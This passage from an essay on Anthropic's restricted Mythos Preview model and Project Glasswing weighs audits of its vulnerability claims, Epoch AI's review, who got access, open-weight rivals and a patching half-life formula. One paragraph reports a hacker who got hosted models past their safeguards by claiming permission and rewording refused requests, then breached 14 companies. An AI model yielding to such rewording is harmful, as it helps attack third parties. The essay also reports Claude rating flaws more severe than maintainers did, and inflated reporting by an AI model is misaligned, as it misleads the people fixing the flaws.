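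After about five months, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the dashboard's totals with Anthropic's more detailed public ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he found that the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Maintainers had also patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat these comparisons. They are a reason to discount the claims about severity, though hundreds of the repairs are real.

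Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Meanwhile, business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model anyone could pay to use, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Having enough people with the authority and time to fix flaws seems to have mattered at least as much as having the best model.

### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) assessed separately how well Mythos Preview finds flaws and how well it builds exploits for known ones. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking tests, mostly about exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

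The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the organisations had also begun spending far more on the search, partly with Anthropic's credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. A security start-up claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

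Epoch AI thought the model mainly helped defenders by raising fewer false alarms and more accurately identifying which flaws were serious. Both save maintainers' time, which was the scarce resource.

If this assessment is right, the restriction withheld the right capability. Attackers most need the ability to build exploits, and Mythos Preview was clearly ahead in it. Defenders could have done much of the search for vulnerabilities with models already on the market, so some of Glasswing's success probably came from the money and attention it attracted.

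### Organisations outside the project

The first group was mainly large technology and finance companies. Makers of operational technology, the equipment that runs machinery in places like power stations and cargo ships, complained that Anthropic had overlooked them, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). Hackers often attack this equipment, and Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) notes that it is harder to patch than ordinary computers. The organisations that needed the most time therefore started late.

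Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, the US government's main cyber defence agency, also had no access in April, although some other agencies did. Europe received no institutional access either, according to CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself For Its Mythos Exclusion*, though Britain's AISI was able to test the model. The partners' findings were confidential at first, but ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported that Anthropic relaxed those terms in May.

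On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group underrepresented industries such as power, water and healthcare. It also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need such tools. Anthropic was trying to widen access further when the export order came in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access for vetted security professionals.

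Any scheme of this kind needs someone to decide who gets access first, and in Project Glasswing a private company, Anthropic, decided. It knew more about the model than any government did, but it had customers to please and no duty to explain a refusal. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might be better suited to run the work in the long term.

### Whether open models made the restriction pointless

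On 26 June the security writer Tom Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". He described a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two older hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The man gave vague instructions and said he had permission to test the systems. The models flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past each objection by rewording the request. Uren thought an open model running on the man's own computer could now do the same.

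The case shows that ordinary hacking does not need a frontier model. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld because of its skill with flaws that nobody had yet found. Uren conceded that a recent open model, Kimi 2.5, was weaker than its hosted rivals at this. Two months later, GLM-5.3's exploits made the argument much stronger. Anthropic had predicted in June that many rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months, and the first open model caught up about four months after the April announcement.

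In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Kristian Stout (2026) expects open models to trail closed models by quarters rather than years, and doubts that a $200-a-month subscription can protect billions of devices. Local models might be the only affordable way to check emails for phishing or review security logs on that many devices. But a few users of a powerful model can protect many people by repairing shared software. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. Every device that installs the patch is protected, whether or not its owner has an AI model.

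A four-month advantage can still be worth having. Uren wants governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos Preview at home, and Project Glasswing was an attempt to prepare before such models spread.

### How much a few months are worth

The value of a head start depends on how fast people make repairs. Suppose defenders get a model L months before attackers can get an open equivalent, and the share of systems still exposed to the flaws it finds halves every h months. The exposure halves L/h times in that period, so the share still exposed when attackers catch up is

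2^(−L/h)

If h is two months, the share of systems exposed halves twice in four months, the low end of AISI's estimate of the lag, leaving 25 per cent exposed. After seven months, the high end, about 9 per cent are still exposed.

The two-month half-life is an assumption, but measurements can replace it. Kenna Security already reports repair times as half-lives, and the Cyentia Institute's figure for the median organisation, a repair rate of 15 per cent a month, implies a half-life of 4.3 months.

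The Glasswing dashboard allows a rough estimate of how long an earlier step, writing the patch, takes. Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches counted in November were for those flaws, about 61 per cent of them still had no patch after more than five months, which implies a half-life of at least seven and a half months. The true half-life could be shorter, because some reports were duplicates or mistakes and Anthropic may have missed some patches.

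| What halves, and how fast | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Unfixed flaws in Google and Microsoft products: 22 days | 2% | 0.1% |
| Exposed systems, as assumed above: 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| Open flaws at the median organisation: 4.3 months | 52% | 32% |
| Reported open-source flaws without a patch: 7.5 months | 69% | 52% |
| Unfixed flaws in Linux and SAP: 900 days | 91% | 85% |

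A head start of a few months is therefore very useful for a browser that updates itself and nearly useless for software that companies update every few years. Open-source users are worse off than any single row suggests, because they have to wait for someone to write the patch before they can install it. Only the ratio of the lead (L) to the repair time (h) matters, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the lead. Developers have little control over when a rival publishes its weights, so funding maintainers and speeding up updates is the more dependable investment.

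The formula is too optimistic in several ways. Some systems never receive updates. If these make up a tenth of the total and the unpatched share of the rest halves every two months, about 18 per cent of all systems are still exposed after seven months instead of 9, and no further delay can bring the figure below 10. The formula also covers only flaws that defenders have found. Attackers with an equivalent model may find others, or rediscover some of the thousands that were waiting for review in November. It also leaves out attacks prompted by the patches.

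The formula doesn't fit misuse outside software. Nothing people did in 2019 steadily reduced their exposure to fake text, so h was effectively infinite and the exposed share would have stayed at 100 per cent however long OpenAI waited. A vaccine can take far longer than seven months to reach people, and defenders would first need to know which pathogen to prepare for.
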